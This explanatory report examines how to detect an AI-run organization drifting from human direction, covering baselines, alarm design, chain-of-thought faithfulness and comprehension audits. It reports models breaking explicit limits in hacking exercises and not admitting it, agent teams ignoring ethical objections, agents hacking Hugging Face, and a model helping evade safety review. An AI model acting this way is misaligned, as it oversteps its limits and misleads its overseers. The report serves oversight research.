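# Signs that an AI-run organization has drifted from human direction

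## What AI-run organizations are and why signs of drift are sought

An AI-run organization is one in which AI agents (software systems that plan and carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction) do most of the work and make many of the decisions, even if humans formally head it. It may be a company, a public agency or a laboratory. Its principals are the humans with the right to direct it, such as owners, a board or elected officials. Its overseers are those who check it, such as directors, auditors and regulators. Both groups see only a small part of what the agents do and must judge from it whether the organization still does what its principals want.

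One example would be a mid-sized logistics company that stores and delivers goods for retailers. Contract hauliers do the driving. AI agents buy the fuel, warehouse space and computing, set the price of each delivery, choose which hauliers and warehouse staff to hire, and write the monthly report to a board of three directors. The board's standing orders are to keep at least two fuel suppliers, serve rural customers even at a thin margin, and borrow nothing without a vote. The shareholders are principals. The directors are principals and overseers, since they give orders and check the results. The outside auditor is only an overseer.

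An organization drifts when its conduct departs from its principals' directions in a lasting way that they have not authorized. If a bug sends one week's fuel orders to a single supplier and somebody fixes it, the company has made an error. If the board votes to drop the second supplier, the company has changed course. But if the agents move all the fuel orders to one supplier over six months while the instruction to use two suppliers is still in force, the company has drifted. This is true whether or not the software has anything resembling an intention, and even if the company's accounts look better as a result.

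*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats human control as setting goals and achieving them, and adds that one must always ask who is in control and at what level. At the logistics company, for example, the purchasing agents could hit every cost target, so control would look intact at the purchasing desk even though the shareholders were no longer getting what they asked for.

### How far practice has gone by late 2026

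The closest real case is much smaller than the logistics company. In July 2026 Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, announced that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. The AI would take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations as human involvement gradually fell, according to Gil's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (2026). BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* reported that Skyfall was looking for a "micro" business and aimed to double the business's revenue in six months.

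By 9 November Skyfall owned three such businesses and was running them with a network of agents called Steve-001. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that one had raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's revenue was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to assess. The figures come from Skyfall, and the first two businesses had run on the system for a little over two months and the third for a week, which is too short to learn much about lasting departures.

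A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. According to Skyfall AI, a "policy engine" checks each action against an ordered list of rules before it runs and returns one of four results: run it, run it and notify the owner, ask for approval, or block it. For example, an owner could let the system issue refunds of up to $30 and hold larger ones. Some rules come from the owner, and the system has learned others.

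The system also changes its own procedures. During a website update, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept handing the same task back and forth, and one of them lacked the access to finish it. The system then rewrote its setup so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Skyfall keeps such changes within the owner's limits, so this isn't drift, and it looks like a sensible repair. Still, an owner who understood how the business worked at purchase may not understand it two months later.

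AI laboratories are a second case, with far more at stake. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) splits the handover of research to AI into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding. The handover of the work itself is far along. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, though how this effort relates to research progress is uncertain. Review is moving the same way. OpenAI's reporting implies that its monitoring passed only 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding-agent sessions on for further review. Less of the deciding has been handed over, as people still set the broad direction and make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar narrowing of the human role at that company. These laboratories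 therefore partly fit the definition above, and the remaining human role is mostly at the top, as in the logistics company.

### Why an organization might drift without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed argument for worrying about this. It concerns whole societies, so applying it to a single company is an extension. The argument has six steps.

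1. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. And the systems depend on human labor and thought, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without that dependence. In the United States consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and by the authors' figures pay for labor has stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders.
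3. If AI replaces the labor and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Workers without wages have less to spend, and strikes lose their force. A government that taxes AI profits comes to resemble a state that lives on oil revenue and has less need of its citizens' consent.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
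5. The systems affect each other, so trouble spreads. Economic power buys policy and shapes opinion, as the tobacco industry showed for decades.
6. If all of them slip together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

An organization can drift from human direction without any AI system scheming. Firms adopt AI because their competitors do, and a firm that insists on strict human oversight risks falling behind firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this drift can happen while every AI system does what its operators locally ask of it.

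Step two happens on a small scale at the logistics company. When people staffed the purchasing desk, a buyer who noticed something odd could object, stall, resign or call a director. This acted as a control, though nobody designed it as one. Replacing the buyers with AI removes it, and the company's accounts don't show the loss.

The main objection is that owners, law and customers still constrain such organizations. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) holds that even a fully automated economy should serve people by providing what their purchases show they want. Owners, presumably, can always shut these organizations down.

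But customers can discipline firms only while they have money, and most people's money comes from work. An automated firm might also sell mainly to other automated firms. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that AI agents are on the way to producing and enforcing law as well as being subject to it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) adds that rights to contract and own property support repeated trade only while trading is worth more to an AI than defecting. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) expects that owners could delegate even big-picture monitoring to machines, which would make a corporate manager more like a trustee than a director. Formal title may not be enough to keep owners in power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who started in a strong position but lost power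 to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

Most of this reply is about an economy that doesn't exist yet. For a logistics company in 2026, the objection is largely right, because the directors can cancel the software contract, a court will enforce their decision, and unhappy retailers can go elsewhere. But each of these remedies depends on somebody noticing a problem. A director who doesn't know that the second fuel supplier has gone will not call a vote about it. The need to notice problems is a much more modest reason to look for signs of drift, and it holds even if the argument about whole societies is wrong.

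### Measures of human influence

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labor and capital. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces. For culture, they suggest comparing how much widely consumed content people and AI each create. They also want early-warning indicators of feedback loops between these areas, such as AI's role in lobbying.

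These proposals offer no data or thresholds, and they explicitly leave open where any tipping point lies and how to tell helpful automation from a harmful loss of influence. Thresholds are also missing for the automation of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI has automated this research and how that affects oversight, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that any such metric leaves open what value would signal excessive risk.

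The measures have another problem when applied to a single organization. The logistics company would score close to 100% on "decisions made primarily by AI" on its first day, because its owners set it up that way. A high score means that drift would be hard to notice and perhaps hard to reverse, not that it has happened.

### What makes an observation an indicator

An indicator is an observable event or value that is more likely if an organization has drifted than if it has not. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of observing it in a drifted organization divided by the probability of observing it in one that has not drifted.

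Suppose the logistics company's largest fuel supplier goes from half of all orders to four-fifths within six months. As an invented example, suppose 30 of every 100 drifted companies would show such a jump, compared with 10 of every 100 companies that had not drifted. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 10, or 3, so seeing the jump triples the odds of drift. If the odds were 1 to 50 before, they are now 3 to 50, which is still low because the starting odds were low. Not seeing the jump is weak evidence against drift. The likelihood ratio is then 70 divided by 90, or about 0.78, so the odds fall by roughly a fifth.

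The ratio for an observation depends on the circumstances. If the largest supplier has just offered a bulk discount, perhaps 25 of every 100 undrifted companies would show the same jump, and the ratio drops to 1.2. The share of decisions that agents make has a ratio near 1 in this company, because it would be high whether or not the company had drifted. Nobody has measured such frequencies for AI-run organizations, so for now any ratio has to be estimated by judgment or by analogy with human organizations.

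Signs of drift can also be leading, appearing before the damage, or lagging, appearing after it. Earlier signs tend to have more innocent explanations. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical defense ministry that hands its supply chain to an AI system. The system optimizes hard for efficiency, reroutes supplies based on its own assessment of threats, and makes purchases that depart from what commanders intended. Its explanations satisfy the people who ask. Over six months the ministry comes to depend on the new arrangements and can no longer override them without disruption. It discovers the weakness only in combat, when forward positions run short. The shortage is an unmistakable lagging sign. The leading signs were in the purchasing records months earlier, where each of them could have passed for good management.

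What an observer can see also depends on access. An insider can read the agents' logs, check their permissions and question staff. An outsider has public filings, procurement databases and whatever customers and suppliers will say. Bollinger and colleagues, drawing on 14 expert interviews, rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as highly feasible to collect but only of medium value for detection, and they note that many of the most telling traces, such as internal software logs, are proprietary. Their framework is untested, because in June 2026 they knew of no confirmed incident to test it on. (AI companies have since disclosed cases of agents breaking into outside systems, but a break-in by particular agents is a different thing from the lasting drift of a whole organization.)

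### The four signs most often proposed

Four signs recur in these proposals, and each has an innocent reading.

A decision is unexplainable if nobody can establish, from records and people, why the organization made it. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that in organizations with weak limits on AI authority, approvers will increasingly sign off on decisions without reconstructing the reasons for them. But a delivery price that depends on thousands of inputs may be impossible to explain and still be what the board would want.

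Self-directed spending occurs when agents commit money or computing without approval, especially when this enlarges their own operation. Kulveit and colleagues include it on their list, and Pistillo and colleagues want laboratories to disclose how much computing their agents can allocate at their own discretion. The innocent explanation is growth, since a company with twice the deliveries needs more computing.

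Fewer vetoes means that humans reject, reverse or change less of what the agents propose. This may be the most ambiguous of the four, because vetoes would fall if the agents improved, but also if a board stopped reading the proposals. Anthropic reports that its staff correct or take over from its model Claude less and less often, and treats this as evidence that the model's code works.

Unverifiable reports contain claims that nobody can check against a source the organization doesn't control. Much can also depend on wording. Skyfall's announcement describes revenue at its second business as "stabilized" after a five-year decline, while the figure given to the press was 3% below the level at purchase. Both can be true. Skyfall also plans public dashboards that show each business's goals, metrics and decisions, but under an anonymous name and without identifying details. There may be good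 commercial reasons for the anonymity, but it leaves readers with no customer, bank or tax records to compare with the dashboard.

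## What counts as human direction, and how departure from it is measured

These signs mean little without a baseline, a record of what the principals asked for. An auditor who finds that the logistics company has a single fuel supplier can call this drift only because the board ordered two. There are at least four candidates for the baseline: the written mandate, the principals' latest instructions, what the principals would endorse if they were fully informed, and the interests of the people the organization is meant to serve. Conduct that complies with one baseline can count as drift from another.

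### Tracking, tracing and control over what people care about

A widely used account of human direction comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system's behavior to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant humans, so that if their reasons were different, the behavior would be different too. A system can get the right results and still fail this condition. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

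The logistics company could fail in the same way. Its agents might serve every rural customer this year only because rural deliveries are profitable. Their conduct would match the board's order exactly, but they would stop if the margin thinned, which is the situation the board wrote the order for. A match between conduct and mandate is therefore much better evidence when the organization had to give something up to follow the mandate.

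Tracing requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets both requirements. The software vendor's engineers and the company's directors could easily end up in the same position. Nobody would then be well placed to notice drift, although this gap wouldn't itself be drift.

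Applying these conditions to a whole company is a modest extension, since the "system" in the original account already includes its human operators. The conditions don't determine which baseline to use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count, and they accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* focuses on people's control over the things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, rather than their control over AI. On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. To stay in control, they need to be able to set and revise goals, sense what is happening and act on it, cope with disturbances, and keep lower-level goals consistent with higher ones.

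For an auditor, this means checking both whether the agents followed orders and whether rural customers get their parcels. The answers can differ when a company measures a goal through a proxy. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery firm counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans it at the address, so a driver can scan the parcel, keep it, and still have a perfect record. But loss of control in this sense is broader than drift. If a flood closes the roads, the board loses control of rural delivery even though the organization hasn't drifted from its direction.

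### Four baselines on four hard cases

Three of the baselines for the logistics company are its written mandate, which is the board's standing orders; the latest instructions, which are whatever a director most recently told the agents; and the people served, who are mainly the retailers and their customers.

An example from *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates informed endorsement well. The head of a research group has an AI agent that manages her correspondence. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. But the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. A reviewer who checked the refusals one at a time would find nothing wrong, but the group head would reject the pattern if she saw it, even though she never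 wrote a rule about students.

**Principals who disagree.** One director tells the pricing agents to raise rural prices until the routes pay for themselves, another tells them to hold prices, and the board hasn't voted. Under the written mandate, rural service continues until a vote changes it. If the latest instruction counts, whoever spoke last wins, and the agents could get the answer they prefer by choosing whom to ask. Full information may not settle the disagreement either. Baum and colleagues accept that reasonable principals may want different things from the same system even when they think carefully and act in good faith. Kozlovski (2025) adds, in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, that weighing the reasons may not identify a single best option. The interests of the people served also conflict, since lower prices for rural delivery may mean higher prices for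 other customers. The written mandate works best here, mainly because it includes a procedure for settling disagreements.

The order to keep two fuel suppliers made sense when every van ran on diesel. If most hauliers have since switched to electric vans, the second contract may supply fuel that nobody needs. Dropping it would breach the written mandate, and the latest instructions don't cover it. This is the best case for informed endorsement, because informed directors would almost certainly approve and no customer would suffer. Still, if the agents may act on approval they only predict, they get to decide which of the board's orders have expired, even though they could easily ask the three directors.

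Suppose the board orders the agents in September to cut a fifth of the warehouse staff, and by December parcels are piling up and the directors regret the order. The agents did as they were told, so they have not drifted from the mandate or the latest instructions. The board's decision, rather than any drift, served the retailers badly. Informed endorsement gives a strange result if "fully informed" includes knowing how December turned out, because obeying the order then counts as drift and ignoring it would have counted as loyalty. The baseline is usable only if it is limited to what the organization knew, or could have found out, when it acted. Even with that limit, it can reveal a fault if the agents had forecast the backlog and kept the forecast from the board, because the directors then gave their order without information that their own company held.

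The agents start renting out spare warehouse space at night, and it makes good money. Their instructions neither forbid this nor mention it. The directors might be delighted, and the retailers may not notice any difference. The change could pass under all four baselines, yet the shareholders now own a storage business that no human decided to start. If control includes setting goals, the board has lost some of its control.

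Baum and colleagues want principals to write a mandate that states the purposes of a delegation, the limits on what the agent may do, the values it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. If the mandate requires a vote on any new source of revenue, the warehouse case is plainly a departure. Without that rule, an auditor can report that nobody authorized the business but will struggle to say what it departs from.

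The most workable baseline is probably the written mandate plus later instructions from people entitled to give them, all dated. Informed endorsement is more useful as a periodic review, in which principals look at patterns of decisions and say whether they accept them. The interests of the people served need a separate measure. If a company overcharges rural customers on its board's orders, it hasn't drifted, and the customers' complaint is with the board. This separation is harder to maintain for a public agency, because its officials are supposed to act for the public.

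### Telling drift from error and from a change of mind

Comparing dates settles many disputes about authorization. If the mandate requires a board vote before the agents rent out warehouse space, and they start in January but the board approves it in July, the company was departing from its mandate for those six months. The minutes should record the departure, because directors may approve a business that is already profitable even if they would have refused it in advance.

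An error can also be unauthorized, but it doesn't last. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that a generative AI tool had reportedly produced. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, some signed without opening the attachments, and somebody added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. This was a serious failure, but on these facts it was a single event. If similar slogans had kept appearing after the company corrected the first one, the failure would look more like drift.

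When principals change their minds without writing it down, the organization can appear to have drifted when it hasn't. If the agents keep following the old order, the principals may feel that the company has drifted, even though its behavior hasn't changed. If the agents pick up the new wish from conversation and act on it, an auditor working from the written record will report drift.

Departure is even harder to measure when the agents drafted the new instructions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that when an organization adopts goals recommended by AI without checking them against its higher priorities, its stated objectives may gradually move away from its actual values without any single decision being clearly wrong. An auditor who compared the organization's conduct with those objectives would find that they matched. It therefore helps to record who drafted each instruction as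 well as who approved it.

### How a baseline slips

Human organizations have lost track of their baselines without noticing, and NASA's space shuttle program is the best-known case. NASA lost Challenger in 1986 after hot gas escaped past a rubber O-ring seal, and Columbia in 2003 after a piece of foam struck it. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes both accidents partly to what she calls the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat departures from expected performance as normal.

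Over several years, engineers repeatedly found O-ring damage after a flight, studied it, judged it acceptable and flew again. Sometimes the next flight came back with less damage, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* mentions one such fix, a heat-resistant putty used as an extra sealant. Some incidents looked too unusual to recur, and others happened so often that they seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted.

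NASA had a formal, adversarial review before each launch, but the reviewers depended on the project engineers for their analysis, and each judgment that the damage was acceptable became part of the basis for the next. The presidential commission on Challenger found that the system for tracking anomalies tracked only those outside the existing database, so once a kind of damage was in the records, more of it raised no alarm. Vaughan stresses that everyone at the agency knew about both problems, and that staff believed that by following the rules they had done everything possible to ensure safety.

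Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire* describes a related process, "practical drift", to explain why two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1994. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, defines practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". People find a shortcut that suits their own part of the work, nothing goes wrong, and the shortcut becomes the way they do the job. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, studies the same accident.

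At NASA, the accepted standard itself changed in steps, each with signed approval. In practical drift, the written rule stays the same while practice moves away from it, so anyone who compared the two would see the gap.

Both ideas come from human organizations, and it isn't clear how well they transfer to AI-run ones. Software can check every action against a written rule, which no squadron could do. But agents that rewrite their own procedures, as Skyfall's do, could also change the document to match what they already do, and a check would then find no gap. The principals therefore need a copy of the baseline that the agents can't edit.

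### Fixed and rolling baselines

An automatic alarm's baseline can shift in the same way. Say the pricing agents raise the average rural delivery price by 1% a month, and the board's dashboard sounds an alarm if the price is more than 5% above its average over the previous three months. If the price is now 100, it was 99.01, 98.03 and 97.06 in those months, for an average of 98.03. The price is therefore about 2% above the baseline. Because the baseline rises with the price, the gap stays at about 2% and the alarm never sounds.

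After 36 months of 1% monthly increases, the price is 43% higher (1.01^36 ≈ 1.43). No agent has refused a rural customer, though many may have left. Even a rise of 2.4% a month, which would more than double the price in three years, would stay under the 5% threshold. The board could lower the threshold to below 2%, but ordinary monthly variation might then trigger it constantly.

A fixed baseline, such as the price on the day the board gave its order, catches this quickly. If the price rises 1% a month, it passes the 5% mark in the fifth month. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated. If the board has allowed the agents to pass on fuel costs, and these justify a 10% increase each year, the alarm sounds in the seventh month and every month after, even though the company is following its instructions. People will learn to ignore the alarm, or somebody will reset the baseline to the current price,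 which turns it back into a rolling baseline if done regularly.

A better option is to keep the original dated figure and adjust it only for changes the principals have authorized. Three authorized annual increases of 10% multiply the price by 1.33. The current price is 1.43 times the original, and dividing 1.43 by 1.33 gives about 1.075, so the price is 7.5% higher than the board authorized. The 5% alarm would sound in the 25th month, which is slow but much better than an alarm that never sounds. This method only works if each authorization includes a number, and for fuel that number should come from a published price index instead of the agents' estimate of their own costs.

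### Why the whole organization has to be measured

Choosing well-behaved models might save a board some of this work, if the models also behave well in teams. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as well as the same model working alone. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models.

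The researchers used 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, based on real US enforcement cases, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. In one of these, a bank wanted 25% more profit from lending, and its most profitable customers included poorer households and minority communities who often refinanced or paid late fees. The other two tasks were software projects. One was a news recommender for a site where false stories attracted more views, and the other was a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The consultancy's agents had separate roles and emailed each other, while in the software team a project manager assigned work to coding agents.

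Language models graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The researchers ran the finished software and measured either views and false stories or costs and missed sepsis cases, depending on the task.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. In the consultancy tasks, they scored 0.55 higher on business and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned full marks, but about 78% of the gap remained without the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal judged 74 of them, giving the teams an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72.

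In one run of the news task, for example, one agent wrote documentation that gave minimizing misinformation as a goal, but another wrote ranking code that put the stories most likely to be false at the top. False stories made up 88% of the team's top 50, compared with 20% of the single agent's. Anyone who read only the documentation would have thought the system was fine. In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns, but their colleagues ignored these concerns and then left them out of later emails. Testing each agent separately could miss both failures, so an auditor has to look at what the organization as a whole produces.

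Whether these teams departed from human direction depends on the baseline. The bank asked for more profit, and the team showed the bank how to get it, while a single agent refused and proposed something else. The single agent therefore departed further from the client's instructions, but the team departed further from Anthropic's constitution and the borrowers' interests. The news task is clearer because its written instructions capped false stories at 5%. Both systems exceeded that limit, the team by far more.

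The gap also varies a lot between models. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. There was no overall gap with two OpenAI models, one of which scored poorly on ethics even when working alone. All the models date from 2025, and only one crowdworker rated each proposal. These results are good evidence that a team can behave worse than its members would alone, but not that it usually does.

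The experiments are much weaker evidence about drift. Every task was a one-off, so they compare two ways of organizing the work but don't follow any organization over time. Other researchers have studied individual agents that lose their goal during long tasks. To observe drift in an organization, somebody would have to run the same team for months under a dated mandate and score its output at regular intervals.

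## Whether humans can reconstruct why a decision was made

Scoring an organization's output against a mandate of known date can show that its conduct has changed, but not why. A board whose fuel orders all go to one supplier needs to know why before it can tell whether this is due to a bug or a good price. An explanation of the decision could be a record of what happened, the cause, a justification offered afterwards, or a responsible person's understanding.

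Suppose the logistics company's purchasing agent orders all of March's diesel from the larger supplier, although the board's instruction to keep two suppliers still stands. The record is complete, with both quotes, the time and size of the order, and a director's approval. The agent also attached a note justifying the choice on the grounds that the larger supplier delivers more reliably.

The cause of a decision is whatever would have changed the decision if it had been different. An engineer could look for it by running the decision again with changed inputs. Suppose an agent placed a whole order with the larger of two suppliers. She swaps the suppliers' reliability scores, and the agent still picks the larger one. She then deletes a line in its instructions about keeping the number of invoices down, and the agent splits the order, which shows that the invoice line caused the original choice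 and the reliability scores didn't.

If nobody runs this test, the company has a record of the decision and a justification for it but doesn't know its cause. It also lacks understanding, because the director read only the note. The board might then press the smaller supplier to deliver more reliably, but the next order would still go to the larger one.

One unexplained decision is only weak evidence of drift, but a company full of them could drift for a long time before anybody noticed.

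### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful when it reflects what drove the answer. If it were reliably faithful, the board could read it to learn why a decision was made.

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking it a question, then asking again with a suggested answer added. If the model switches to the suggestion, the hint probably drove the answer, and faithful reasoning would normally mention it. In results collected in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one example, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from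 the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Hint tests may make written reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, although its experiments used only small and medium-sized models on multiple-choice questions. According to earlier work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but a model may also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026)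 tests whether errors inserted into the reasoning affect what follows, and finds that the result depends on the difficulty of the task. The reasoning behind a complicated delivery schedule may therefore be more informative than the reasoning behind a routine fuel order, but a company can also drift from human direction through routine orders.

Newer models working as agents have similar problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with explicit limits, and every model it analyzed sometimes tried to break them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models often wrote no reasoning about the forbidden step. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for that step. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they said it was wrong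 less than half the time. In some cases, a model wrote about whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. Written reasoning can thus be useful evidence when it reveals a problem, but the absence of such reasoning is only weak evidence that there was no problem.

### Running the decision again

The engineer's test on the fuel order resembles a method developed at Anthropic and its fellows program and described in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The software collects 30 responses to each of many prompts and flags unexpected behavior. An AI investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behavior recurs.

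In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors. In another case, a model helped an employee covertly avoid safety review and legal oversight, and the investigator traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

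A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another AI predict which edits would change the behavior. They trust the measured effects of each edit more than the investigator's written explanation, which may be partly wrong or miss a cause.

This is probably the best available way to find the cause of a single decision, provided that the company has kept the exact inputs and can still run the same version of the model. It would be harder to apply to a decision that emerged from weeks of messages between agents. For example, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, investigators at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, some of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably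 can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and still doubted whether the AI had described the agents' conduct accurately. Few boards would spend that much to find out why their company had lost a fuel supplier.

### Comprehension audits

Even when an engineer has found the cause, the people responsible may not know it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose testing directly what these people know. The test is designed for AI laboratories, but much of it could apply to other organizations.

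The auditors examine a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the organization's products or beliefs. It might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training method, and may involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for it, no matter how much of it AI did.

Auditors can do only a limited number of audits, so they choose some contributions for their importance or novelty, some because of warning signs such as a decline in human review, and some at random. They study the code, experiments and decision records without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to prepare. If the meeting doesn't take place within the allowed time, the work goes on hold.

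The meeting works like a thesis defense and might last up to ninety minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyze it or compose answers. Team members must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. At least one human must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, though no single person has to know everything.

The team needs a deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves, and the process that led to it, but only good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain a model's internal workings beyond what the industry understands. By analogy, the logistics company's directors would have to explain why they allowed a single supplier, but not what happened inside the purchasing agent's neural network.

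The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps that are in less critical areas or were left by staff who have moved on, and it sets a deadline for closing them. After a failure, the laboratory must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force meanwhile. Individuals face no discipline for failing, a rule meant to encourage honesty.

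One of the paper's two fictional cases shows why follow-up questions matter. A team has built a tool that compares versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on. The team's leader explains the design well and adds that the tool excludes any run that ended early. When an auditor asks to see this in the code, they find that the tool instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. The tool could therefore have chosen an unfinished run, and nobody knows whether it has. The team fails the audit even though people had reviewed every change to the code.

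In the second case, an engineer can't say why a test score swung by six points and draws a faulty conclusion from a repeat run. The team still passes because the engineer noticed the swing, listed the likely causes and logged it as unresolved. Passing therefore doesn't rule out drift. A manager who knows exactly why the company dropped its second supplier, but never told the board, could also pass.

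#### How many audits are enough

Let *p* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit, and suppose the auditors pick *n* contributions at random. Each has a 1 − *p* chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give 1 − 0.75^17, or about 99.2%. Sixteen would fall just short of 99%. If only 5% would fail, the auditors need 90. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers of audits:

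| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen straight passes would be strong evidence against a failure rate of 25%, but at a 5% rate they would still happen about 42% of the time. The table also assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they miss half, a true rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, the chance of catching at least one failure in 17 audits drops to about 90%, and it takes 35 audits to get back to 99%. The table also assumes that the results are independent, which they wouldn't be if one careless team did most of the work.

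Comprehension audits are still a proposal, and no laboratory appears to have tried one. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge the lack of real-world experience and outline a three-month pilot that would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff's time. If the pilot found few gaps, the result would not show whether staff understood their work or the audit was bad at finding gaps. Auditors may also lack independence if they rely on the laboratory for money or access.

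At New York University's Stern business school, students in one course handed in thoughtful projects, but many couldn't explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes how the course then used a voice AI to hold oral exams. The students' difficulty explaining their projects supports the idea that good written work can hide a lack of understanding, though students have different incentives from a research team.

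### The flash crash of 2010

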